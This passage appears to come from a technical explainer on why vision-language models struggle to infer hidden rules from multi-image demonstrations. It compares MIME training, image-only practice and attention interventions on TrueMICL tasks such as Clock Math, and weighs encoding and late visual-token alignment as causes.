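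Training data is the best-supported explanation. Shabtay and colleagues trained three VLMs on MIME, their set of prompts with hidden rules, and average accuracy on 11 tasks rose by 8.1 to 18.0 points. In another experiment, they retrained LLaVA-1.5-13B from its original instruction data, adding either MIME or an equal number of ordinary multi-image conversations. The conversations raised its TrueMICL score from 18.9% to 21.5%, while MIME raised it to 39.7%, so practice with multiple images evidently explains little of MIME's gain.

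Practice with the pictures alone helped much less than MIME. When Shabtay and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the same query images with the rule stated and no demonstrations, its average on five TrueMICL tasks rose by 2.5 points, compared with about 17 from MIME. On Clock Math, where MIME had helped most, the model did slightly worse than before training.

They also tested whether more attention to images was the reason. In one version of the training, they hid each demonstration's answer half the time so that the model had to get more from the images. The model then attended more to demonstration images in its later layers, but its average accuracy was 77.4%, the same as with ordinary MIME training. Low attention to images may therefore be more a symptom than the main cause.

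Weak encoding can't explain Qwen3-VL-8B's failures with clocks and digits, because the model produced near-perfect transcriptions with the same encoder. Weak encoding could still matter for pictures that are harder to describe. Poor alignment and late application are harder to separate, because when visual tokens become word-like only in later layers, the model has fewer layers left to build and use a rule. Whatever the cause, it weakens the rule without blocking it completely, since the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 66.6% with four demonstrations to 84.6% with 16.

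The training explanation is also compatible with both of these, because training must change something inside the model. If MIME works by making visual tokens usable in earlier layers, moving states from later layers back to earlier ones should help an untrained model much more than a trained one. Nikankin and colleagues tried moving states this way only with single images and left prompts with several images to future work.
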